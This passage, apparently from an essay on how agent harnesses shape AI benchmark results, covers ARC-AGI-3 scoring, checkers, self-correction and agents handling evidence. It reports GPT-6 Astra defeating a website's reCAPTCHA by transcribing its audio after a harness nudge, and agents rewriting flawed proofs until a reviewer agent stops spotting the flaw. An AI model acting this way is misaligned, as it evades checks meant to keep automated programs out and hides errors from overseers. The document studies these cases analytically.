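$$s_l = \min\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

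Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 0.25. Later levels count for more in the score for a whole game. If an agent completes the first $k$ of $L$ levels, its score is

$$S = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,s_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels. An agent matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and never completes the last. It scores $(1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15$, or about 32%, although it completed four levels. The final score is the average over all games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human play.

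Thinking, writing notes and running code do not count as actions, but an agent that forgets what a button does may have to press it again, which counts as another action.

ARC Prize has changed its scoring. An earlier version used the second-best human as the baseline and capped each level's score at 1. Scores from before and after the change are comparable only if someone recalculates them.

### The two settings that OpenAI changed

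OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. When OpenAI's researchers looked at the records in July 2026, they found two causes in the harness.

After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 boards fit if each enters the context in full, and a game can take hundreds of actions.

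OpenAI then ran the public games in a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says it uses these settings when training its models and in ChatGPT and Codex. These are the company's own results for its own model. It gives only the combined effect of the two changes, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

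### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses and published the results on 3 September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features that a model's maker designed for it. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results for the semi-private games:

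| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

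The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at the max setting to about 80 at low. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. But chance is very unlikely to explain why the adapter did far better at all six settings.

The adapter was also cheaper every time, although all twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

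A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it played many levels efficiently and never completed others. The second seems more likely, because ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game's mechanics, they generally play it about as efficiently as people. In the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

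TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the 96.7% in the last row. Astra in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none scored 34 points higher than Astra in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra may still have reasoned about the games, since a model can also work through a problem in its visible text.

The last row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had none to preserve, so the 61-point gain must have come from something else, perhaps compaction. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with effort set to none as with low effort. It may have written more of its thinking in visible notes, which the harness kept, but the difference could also be a fluke of single runs. To find out, ARC Prize would have to test each feature separately and repeat the runs.

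### Claude Opus 5 and the 99.95% claim

In July 2026, before Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set the record on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16%, measured only at high effort. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later claimed a nearly perfect score for the same model in a harness built with Strands, an open-source agent toolkit. Strands Agents presents the difference as a measure of how much intelligence goes unused without a harness.

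The two scores almost certainly come from different games. Strands Agents does not name its task set, but reports that the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", and the public set also has 25 games. ARC Prize does not release the semi-private games it uses for verified scores.

The rules were different too. ARC Prize does not let models run code by default, whereas the Strands harness, which builds on *PRO-LONG*, let Opus 5 search a log of the whole game and write and run its own programs. ARC Prize did not run the Strands test. Even on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside developers can submit results, ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported unless marked otherwise. The harness's makers published their code, so others can try to repeat the result.

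ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, which makes the claim more impressive. But developers can practise on public games and adjust a harness until it works. Comparing results on the public games alone is fairer. The Decoder reported in July that models had solved six of the 25 in ARC Prize's tests, and that Opus 5 was the first to solve five of those. In the Strands harness, Opus 5 reportedly solved all 25.

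That is still a large improvement if it holds up, but it can't all be attributed to memory, because the agent could also test plans in code without using any actions. The published code creates a new agent whenever the planned moves run out, so knowledge passes from one plan to the next mainly through files. This suggests that an agent can do without its old private reasoning if it has the full record and a way to search it.

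### Whether managing memory is part of the test

OpenAI objects that the Standard harness discards work the model has already done and makes the model redo it. Human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next and didn't have to reconstruct a plan from a list of their own actions. The adapter adds no hints about the games, since everything it carries over comes from the game or the model's own work. Consistent with OpenAI's account, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses.

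ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It argues that recognising what will matter later is part of learning an unfamiliar game, and that the adapter does some of this for the model. Astra can take good notes, and invented a compact notation in which "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn and the player's position, load and direction. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with notes like these.

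This is a reasonable demand to make of an AGI, but a weaker basis for comparing models with people. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no scratch pad. They relied on ordinary memory, whereas the Standard harness tests whether a model can replace its memory with notes. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

The shared interface is clearly better for comparing companies. Each company's adapter would have its own features, so a difference between two adapter scores could come from the models or from the software around them. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

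ARC Prize also worries about harnesses that contain their designers' solutions. The Decoder reports that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a handmade harness on the game the harness was designed for, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. That is a good reason to exclude such harnesses, but it does not apply to Astra's adapter, which has general features and did well on games that ARC Prize does not publish. Noqta quotes François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, as prohibiting harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allowing general settings "available to all API users". The adapter seems to meet this condition. According to TNW, it uses documented features that any developer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. The features still belong to OpenAI,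 and outsiders cannot read the reasoning they preserve.

A shared interface can also favour some models over others. A model that learned to keep notes may do better with it than one that learned to rely on its preserved reasoning. The Decoder reports that part of the argument in July was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. The Standard harness has also changed over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry context forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, estimating that doing so would cost $40,000, so their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

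Both harnesses give the model some memory between moves, so neither measures the model alone. But Astra's weights were the same in both, so its lower scores in the Standard harness cannot mean that it was unable to work out the rules. It probably had not memorised the semi-private games either. ARC Prize admits that some of their content could leak through the companies' systems, but a model that knew the solutions should have done well in both harnesses.

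ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model a game's rules. We also cannot infer much from the results about how well Astra would remember evidence for a decision like the refund. A player who forgets what a button does can press it again, but a shop's agent that loses the date of a chat may never notice that the date is missing.

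## What tools, checkers and repeated attempts contribute

Besides managing a model's memory, a harness can run programs for it, test its answers, or call it many times and keep one of the results. Each of these can raise a score without changing the model.

### Writing a program for a puzzle

A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, far more than the models in Apple's tests could write out, but Lawsen's models solved it with a short program. In Python, such a program might look like this:

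```python
def move(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        move(n - 1, spare, source, target)

move(15, "left", "middle", "right")
```

To move a stack, the program moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it. It moves each smaller stack the same way until no disks are left. The model writes this program in six lines, and the computer runs it to print all 32,767 moves.

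The six lines contain the idea that solves the puzzle for every $n$, which is to reduce a stack of $n$ disks to a stack of $n - 1$. The computer adds exact repetition, which the models lacked. But this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. A better test would change the rules so that the standard program no longer worked.

Research problems offer better evidence, because they have no standard program to copy. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs Gemini models in a harness for mathematicians. On one question about geometric tilings, the system turned the core of the problem into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which means finding out whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition on a list. It then used the software library PySAT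 to search for such a choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Deep Think both tried to answer the question by theory alone, which was much harder.

PySAT did the searching, but the agent had to work out how to translate the problem for PySAT, which took several non-trivial adaptations. If the agent had translated it wrongly, PySAT would have given a correct answer to a different question. We usually credit engineers for setting up the equations they solve with software, and it seems fair to credit the agent for the translation in the same way. The harness also influenced the choice of method. The two base models could run code too, but their harness made it hard to develop and test larger programs.

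Tools help less with the refund decision. The shop's agent could use a date calculator to find that the customer wrote 41 days after delivery, but no program can calculate whether an unanswered chat counts as a report.

### A model that proposes and a program that tests

Kambhampati doubts that models reason through the steps they write. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes using a model to suggest plans and other programs to test them. In Blocksworld, for example, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A program called VAL checks the plan one action at a time and rejects it if an action is impossible or the blocks end up in the wrong place. The harness sends the errors it finds back to the model, which tries again.

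Any plan this loop returns is correct, provided that VAL has a correct description of the blocks and the possible actions. VAL alone guarantees this, but the loop can return a plan only if the model proposes a correct one.

GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems in one attempt. It solved 82% when it could revise its plans over up to 15 rounds, using errors reported by the plan checker VAL. With the same feedback, it solved only about 10% of problems in a version that renamed the actions and objects, although the renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. These results are now of historical interest, but they show that a perfect checker cannot make up for poor proposals.

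In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that we can avoid crediting models with reasoning of their own if we recognise that they generate candidate answers for something else to check. This seems hasty, because mathematicians also send their proofs to referees, and needing a referee doesn't make a proof a guess. The quality of a model's proposals is better evidence than whether they need checking, since a model whose first plan is usually right has contributed more than one that needs 15 rounds.

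Models also differ in how well they use a checker's feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a set number of words or a particular word at the end of a sentence. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers asked another Qwen model for up to 20 more words, its median edit left the word count unchanged. In failed runs, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Large differences remained when models started from the same draft, so success depends on the model's own ability to act on criticism.

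Lean is the counterpart of VAL for mathematics. AlphaProof, part of the Google DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes its proofs in Lean's formal language. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, note that a proof Lean accepts is certain to be sound, but most mathematicians find such proofs hard to read. Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof of the translation does not establish the original statement.

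Kambhampati and colleagues allow a model to act as critic where no formal test exists, for example on questions of style, but without any guarantee. The refund is one of these cases.

### When a model checks its own work

Kambhampati and his colleagues doubt that a model can do without an outside checker if it mainly retrieves something close to an answer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but they argue that retrieving a verdict need not be any easier than retrieving a solution.

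*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examines whether GPT-4 can improve its answers to arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring problems and planning problems by criticising and revising them. In almost every task, this made its results worse, partly because it rejected many correct answers. It did much better with a reliable outside checker. Most of that improvement remained when the researchers removed the criticism and simply repeated the original question until the checker accepted an answer, so GPT-4 had gained mainly from having more attempts and a reliable way to choose among them.

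Larger tests in 2026 give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 openly available models to reconsider their answers without any new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on its first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

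$$\Delta = (1 - A)R - AH$$

Two of the models in the study show why the starting point matters:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers it corrected | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers it spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it started with so many more right answers that reconsidering still lowered its accuracy. At the smaller model's rates, reconsidering would stop helping once 65% of the first answers were right. Stronger models' errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own mistakes, because stronger models' mistakes are deeper.

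The wording of the request also matters. In a separate test of 11 models on the reading questions, all five of Zhang's instructions lowered average accuracy, though a neutral instruction lowered it the least. When pressed to change their answers, models lost more correct answers than they gained.

Self-correction works better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which are hard to solve but easy to check by substituting the proposed values. Reviewing their answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On a set of harder multiple-choice questions, Haiku did so on 13.25% and gained nothing overall. It also did worse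 at Codenames, a word-clue game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

These results are evidence that the ease of checking makes a difference to a language model. They are weaker evidence that the models found their own mistakes, because Stav and colleagues compared two passes with one, and a fresh second attempt might have produced some of the same improvement. Still, the unqualified claim that models cannot correct themselves is now too broad.

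### What repeated attempts add

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time and the attempts are independent, its chances over $k$ attempts are

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability $p = 0.2$, then over $k = 10$ attempts it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once and about one chance in ten million of succeeding every time. A mathematician who needs only one proof can discard nine failed attempts, but a shop with ten complaints needs a good decision on each. Even an agent that gets each decision right with probability 0.9 gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

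The 89% applies to a single problem that the model has a one-in-five chance of solving on each attempt. An average benchmark score of 20% could instead mean that the model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case ten attempts would solve no more problems than one.

Producing a right answer somewhere among ten is also not enough, because the harness has to pick it out. Suppose a checker accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. Then

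$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1 - p)b}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, this comes to $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)$, or 69%. The checker makes the right decision nine times out of ten, but nearly a third of the answers it accepts are wrong because wrong answers outnumber right ones four to one before checking. The table uses the same $p$ and $a$ and assumes that the harness returns the first answer the checker accepts.

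| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Chance of returning a right answer within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 86% |
| 1% | 96% | 84% |
| 10% | 69% | 66% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so ten attempts give no better chance of a right answer than one. More attempts would raise the 86% towards 100% with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, but they could not raise the chance above 69% with one that accepts a tenth of wrong answers.

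If there is no checker, the harness can take a majority vote among the attempts, a method called self-consistency that Guo and colleagues class as prompt engineering. On a yes-or-no question, if a model is right in 60% of its runs, a vote among 11 runs will be right about 75% of the time. But if the model is right in only 40% of its runs, the vote will be right only about 25% of the time. Voting therefore reinforces the answer the model already tends to give. It would make the shop's decisions on similar complaints more uniform, but it would add no evidence about any complaint.

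A harness can also start several sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and contexts. They may work on different parts of a job, try different approaches to the same problem, or review each other's work. If they all run the same model, a reviewer may miss the same mistakes the writer missed, and then the formulas above are too optimistic.

### Two systems for mathematics

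Huang and Yang's harness uses one model, without tools, as both solver and checker. The solver writes a solution to an olympiad problem and improves it. In a separate call, the checker goes through the solution step by step and lists errors and gaps in the argument, which the solver then tries to repair. The harness accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. If the checks were independent and as accurate as the one in the example, a right solution would pass all five 59% of the time, and a wrong one 0.001% of the time. The real checks are unlikely to be independent, but repeating them still helps when the checker misses an error by chance.

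The AI co-mathematician divides the work among more agents. A coordinator sets up parallel lines of work, each with its own coordinator that can call on sub-agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The coding agent cannot mark its code as finished until the code passes its tests and a reviewer agent approves it.

| System and model | Test | Base model | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
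| Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 olympiad | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Huang and Yang, Grok-4 | 2025 olympiad | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Huang and Yang, GPT-5 | 2025 olympiad | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 university competition | 57.7% | 94.5% |
| AI co-mathematician, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48% (23 of 48 problems) |

Huang and Yang give their olympiad score as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. The olympiad baselines come from MathArena, an independent evaluator, which had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best for people to grade. The base models could therefore already make repeated attempts and select among them. The harness added criticism and revision, and probably more computation, since it could run the whole procedure several times. Six problems is also a small sample. The university competition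 is better evidence because MathArena ran that test too, and the competition took place after Huang and Yang published their code.

This self-correction worked without outside feedback. A checker can examine each step of a written proof, so it has more to assess than it would with a bare "yes" or "no". Huang and Yang report that their checker seldom missed serious errors but sometimes objected to trivial gaps. They did not measure how often either happened.

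The 48% was the highest score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, when Google published it in May 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. But the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours for each problem and no token limit, while Epoch's usual harness limits tokens. The 29-point difference therefore reflects extra computation as well as the reviewers and tools, and we cannot tell how much each contributed.

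Zheng and colleagues also describe what they call reviewer-pleasing bias. An agent that cannot repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer finds the flaw. The agent removes the errors that the reviewer points out and leaves the ones it misses, so the reviewer can become less reliable as revision continues. At other times the agents never agree, and their arguments get worse with each round.

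In one successful case, the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory. A reviewer agent found a gap in the proposed proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, thought the strategy was very clever, and saw how to fill the gap. The system had produced both the main idea and the objection, but a person had to recognize that the idea was worth saving.

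### Which steps the model started

A final score does not show whether the model or the harness took the steps that led to it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) used agents' records to separate the steps that a model began on its own, those it took after a message from the harness, and those that the harness performed itself.

Researchers compared ten pairs of runs, each with the same model and task in two harnesses, and found 192 signals that something had gone wrong. The model began the response on its own in 180 cases, or 94%. Its most common response was to diagnose the problem or make a targeted repair, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers scored only one run of each task, so chance may explain some differences.

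They could recover only when the harness reported the failure to them. In one task, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had to move some text in an image. In both harnesses, it left out the command that closes GIMP, the image editor, so the program waited for more input. One harness, PI, set no time limit on commands and sent nothing back, and the run ended after 40 minutes with no image. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already saved the image, and passed the task. In PI it had no chance to recover, which a table of scores would not show.

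General reminders did much less. Before an agent finishes, openJiuwen prompts it to check every requirement again. The reminder led to extra tests but did not decide the outcome in any pair the researchers read. In one task, Kimi had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. It compared its output with the wrong frame of its own simulation and found no difference. After the reminder, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison and again reported a perfect match, although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. As in Zhang's tests, telling the model to check again gave it no new evidence.

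Prompted steps can also raise a score in ways that a company might not want. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, Astra stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the harnesses then ended the run, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent a standard message, "Continue working on the original task." Astra then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and received full marks. Li and colleagues point out that a company might prefer the two runs that scored zero, in which the agent left the test to a person.

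## How agents handle evidence over a long task

If the model in the refund case had read the contact log and then refused the refund as though the chat did not exist, we would say it judged badly. We expect people with good judgement to use the evidence they collect, drop beliefs the evidence counts against, and stay within their authority. An agent that works for hours or days has many chances to fail at these things, and researchers can look for such failures in the record of its actions.

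### Labelling the steps of an investigation

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. In four areas, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In three, it has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the metal ions in a solution, or the wiring of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule from chemicals that can be bought, falls in between.

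In the ion task, the agent works in a simulated laboratory. It can add reagents, filter off solids, measure acidity or hold a sample in a flame, and the software calculates what the agent would observe. The sample is limited, so the agent should choose tests that distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, in two simple harnesses. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. The other accepts tool calls in a structured format. In ReAct, Sonnet averaged 100% at building catalyst surfaces, a task with a known procedure, but 60% on the easiest ion tasks and 28% on the hardest. GPT-4o scored 6% and 0% on the same ion tasks.

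To see how the agents reached their answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 ReAct traces, which are records of complete runs. An agent identifying a white solid might produce steps like these:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "The solid may be silver chloride." |
| Test | Add ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride |
| Evidence | The solid does not dissolve |
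| Judgement | "Silver chloride would have dissolved." |
| Update | "It may be lead chloride instead." |
| Commitment | The agent settles on lead without testing for it |

Sonnet then drew links between the steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgement that used it. Evidence with no link to a later step counted as ignored, and a hypothesis with no link to a test counted as untested.

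By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. In 26% of traces they revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it, and in 71% they never revised one. Only 7% of traces contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

Two traces show these failures. In one, Sonnet asked for molecules with the right chemical formula and received a list of 20 that included the correct answer, then guessed at structures without consulting the list. In the other, it simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. It wrote that its proposed molecule could not be correct, then attributed the mismatch to the simulation and submitted the molecule anyway.

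### What the 68% measures

The percentages are less straightforward than these examples. A single ignored result appears to be enough to put a trace among the 68%. Suppose an agent overlooks 5% of its results at random. Over 22 results, the chance that it overlooks at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{22} \approx 0.68$$

Agents could make 20 to 40 model calls per task, so many traces may have contained a similar number of results. Longer investigations give an agent more chances to overlook evidence. This may be why Sonnet, which scored highest and made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, while GPT-OSS did so in 35%.

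The labelling also made evidence more likely to be counted as ignored. Sonnet had to label every tool result as evidence, apparently including routine messages about files, and to leave out any link it was unsure about. It read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed an agent using a result much later. The harnesses may also have contributed to agents ignoring evidence, because they cut earlier tool results to 100 characters when the context filled up.

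Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces and agreed with Sonnet 95.7% of the time. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.067, because they marked almost every label as correct and so would often have agreed by chance. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.853. The experts were also reviewing labels that Sonnet had already assigned, and a wrong link in a finished diagram is easier to spot than a missing one.

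The 26% has a different problem, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. How often agents revise a hypothesis *when evidence contradicts it* would be more useful, and a breakdown by model gives some indication. Sonnet revised its hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, compared with 21% and 24% for GPT-4o. A trace can contain both, but Sonnet seems to have responded to contradictions much better than the older GPT-4o did. This counts against the researchers' claim that stronger models reason in much the same pattern as weaker ones.

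A passage in the paper's appendix also gives the rate of revision after refutation as 4% for Sonnet and 1% for GPT-4o. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 26%. The breakdown by model is probably correct, since it averages 25%.

All these figures describe what the agents wrote, which may differ from how they reached their answers, as the experiments with hints showed. Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, but their results, methods and stated limitations describe no people doing the tasks. Chemistry students would probably leave some results unused too. Researchers could ask students to think aloud in the same simulated laboratory and label the records of their work in the same way. The study is good evidence that agents sometimes ignore important results, but without such a comparison it cannot show that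 they do so more often than people.

### Starting from an earlier run

The same researchers tested whether agents would do better with a head start. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and copied part of an earlier run into a new agent's history. They copied either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The harness reran the copied tool calls so that the state of the laboratory matched the history.

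When the task was to train a model that predicts a material's properties, agents improved after receiving one or two steps from a successful run. On the ion, molecular structure and synthesis tasks, they improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. Receiving nearly all of a failed run sharply reduced success on the ion and molecular structure tasks, to 12% or less.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better context cannot fix how these models reason. But the first two steps of an ion analysis may do little more than list the available reagents, and a person would gain little from them either. The failed runs are more informative, because they suggest that agents tend to continue a mistaken line of reasoning once it is in their context. This may have another cause, though, because repeating the failed run's tests also used up the sample, and an agent that noticed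 the mistake may have had too little left to correct it.

### Where the 41.4% and 1.5% come from

The study also estimates how much the model and the harness each affected success. The researchers first gave the three models separate quizzes on the knowledge and the reasoning that each area requires. They estimated ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer is

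$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers then predicted success on the laboratory tasks from these abilities, the task and its scope, the harness, and how fully the harness described its tools.

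Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this statistical model explained, and the task and its scope for 30.1%. The harness accounted for 1.5% and the detail of the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

These shares describe which differences between runs went with differences in success, so the 41.4% figure is not the proportion of the work the model did. The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to a leading model of late 2025. The two harnesses were both minimal, with no searchable log, summaries or reviewer agents, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out more elaborate designs. If they had tested three similar models in ten very different harnesses, the harness's share could have been much larger, which is one reason studies of harness effects disagree.

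A small average effect can also hide a large effect on one model. GPT-OSS scored 0% at building catalyst surfaces in ReAct and 100% in the other harness, while Sonnet scored 100% in both. GPT-OSS produced badly formatted responses in 41% of its traces, and the researchers deliberately added no software to repair them. The statistical model uses a single effect for each harness across all three models, so it does not represent this difference directly. The 1.5% therefore supports only the conclusion that switching between these two harnesses made little difference on average.

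### Two research questions and six days

Nobody appears to have repeated the labelling of traces with newer models. In the nearest test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments and web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

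The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to fix only one bug, in the harness. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The main problem was how the agents treated evidence. Their first ideas were reasonable and similar to the original authors', but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on tables discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then set out to argue that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left but never tried another approach.

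A small calculation shows why such experiments should have changed the agents' minds very little. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right. A weak experiment would fail 70% of the time even if the idea were right, and 95% of the time if it were wrong. After one failure, the chance that the idea is right is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 42\%$$

A failure in a better experiment, one that would fail only 10% of the time if the idea were right, would reduce the chance that the idea is right to about 10%. It makes sense to abandon the idea after that result, but to run a better experiment after a failure in the weaker one. Good judgement means changing your mind as far as the evidence warrants. Counting revisions, as Ríos-García and colleagues did, would not show whether an agent does this, because an agent can change its mind too easily as well as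 too rarely.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. A reviewer agent read their drafts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but listed them among minor ones. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools.

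The agents were poor at deciding what to do next, but they handled some evidence well and were honest about what they found. The agent working on personas tested a rival method, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. The other agent got a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion, checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues searched the records for hidden or misrepresented results and found none in the final papers.

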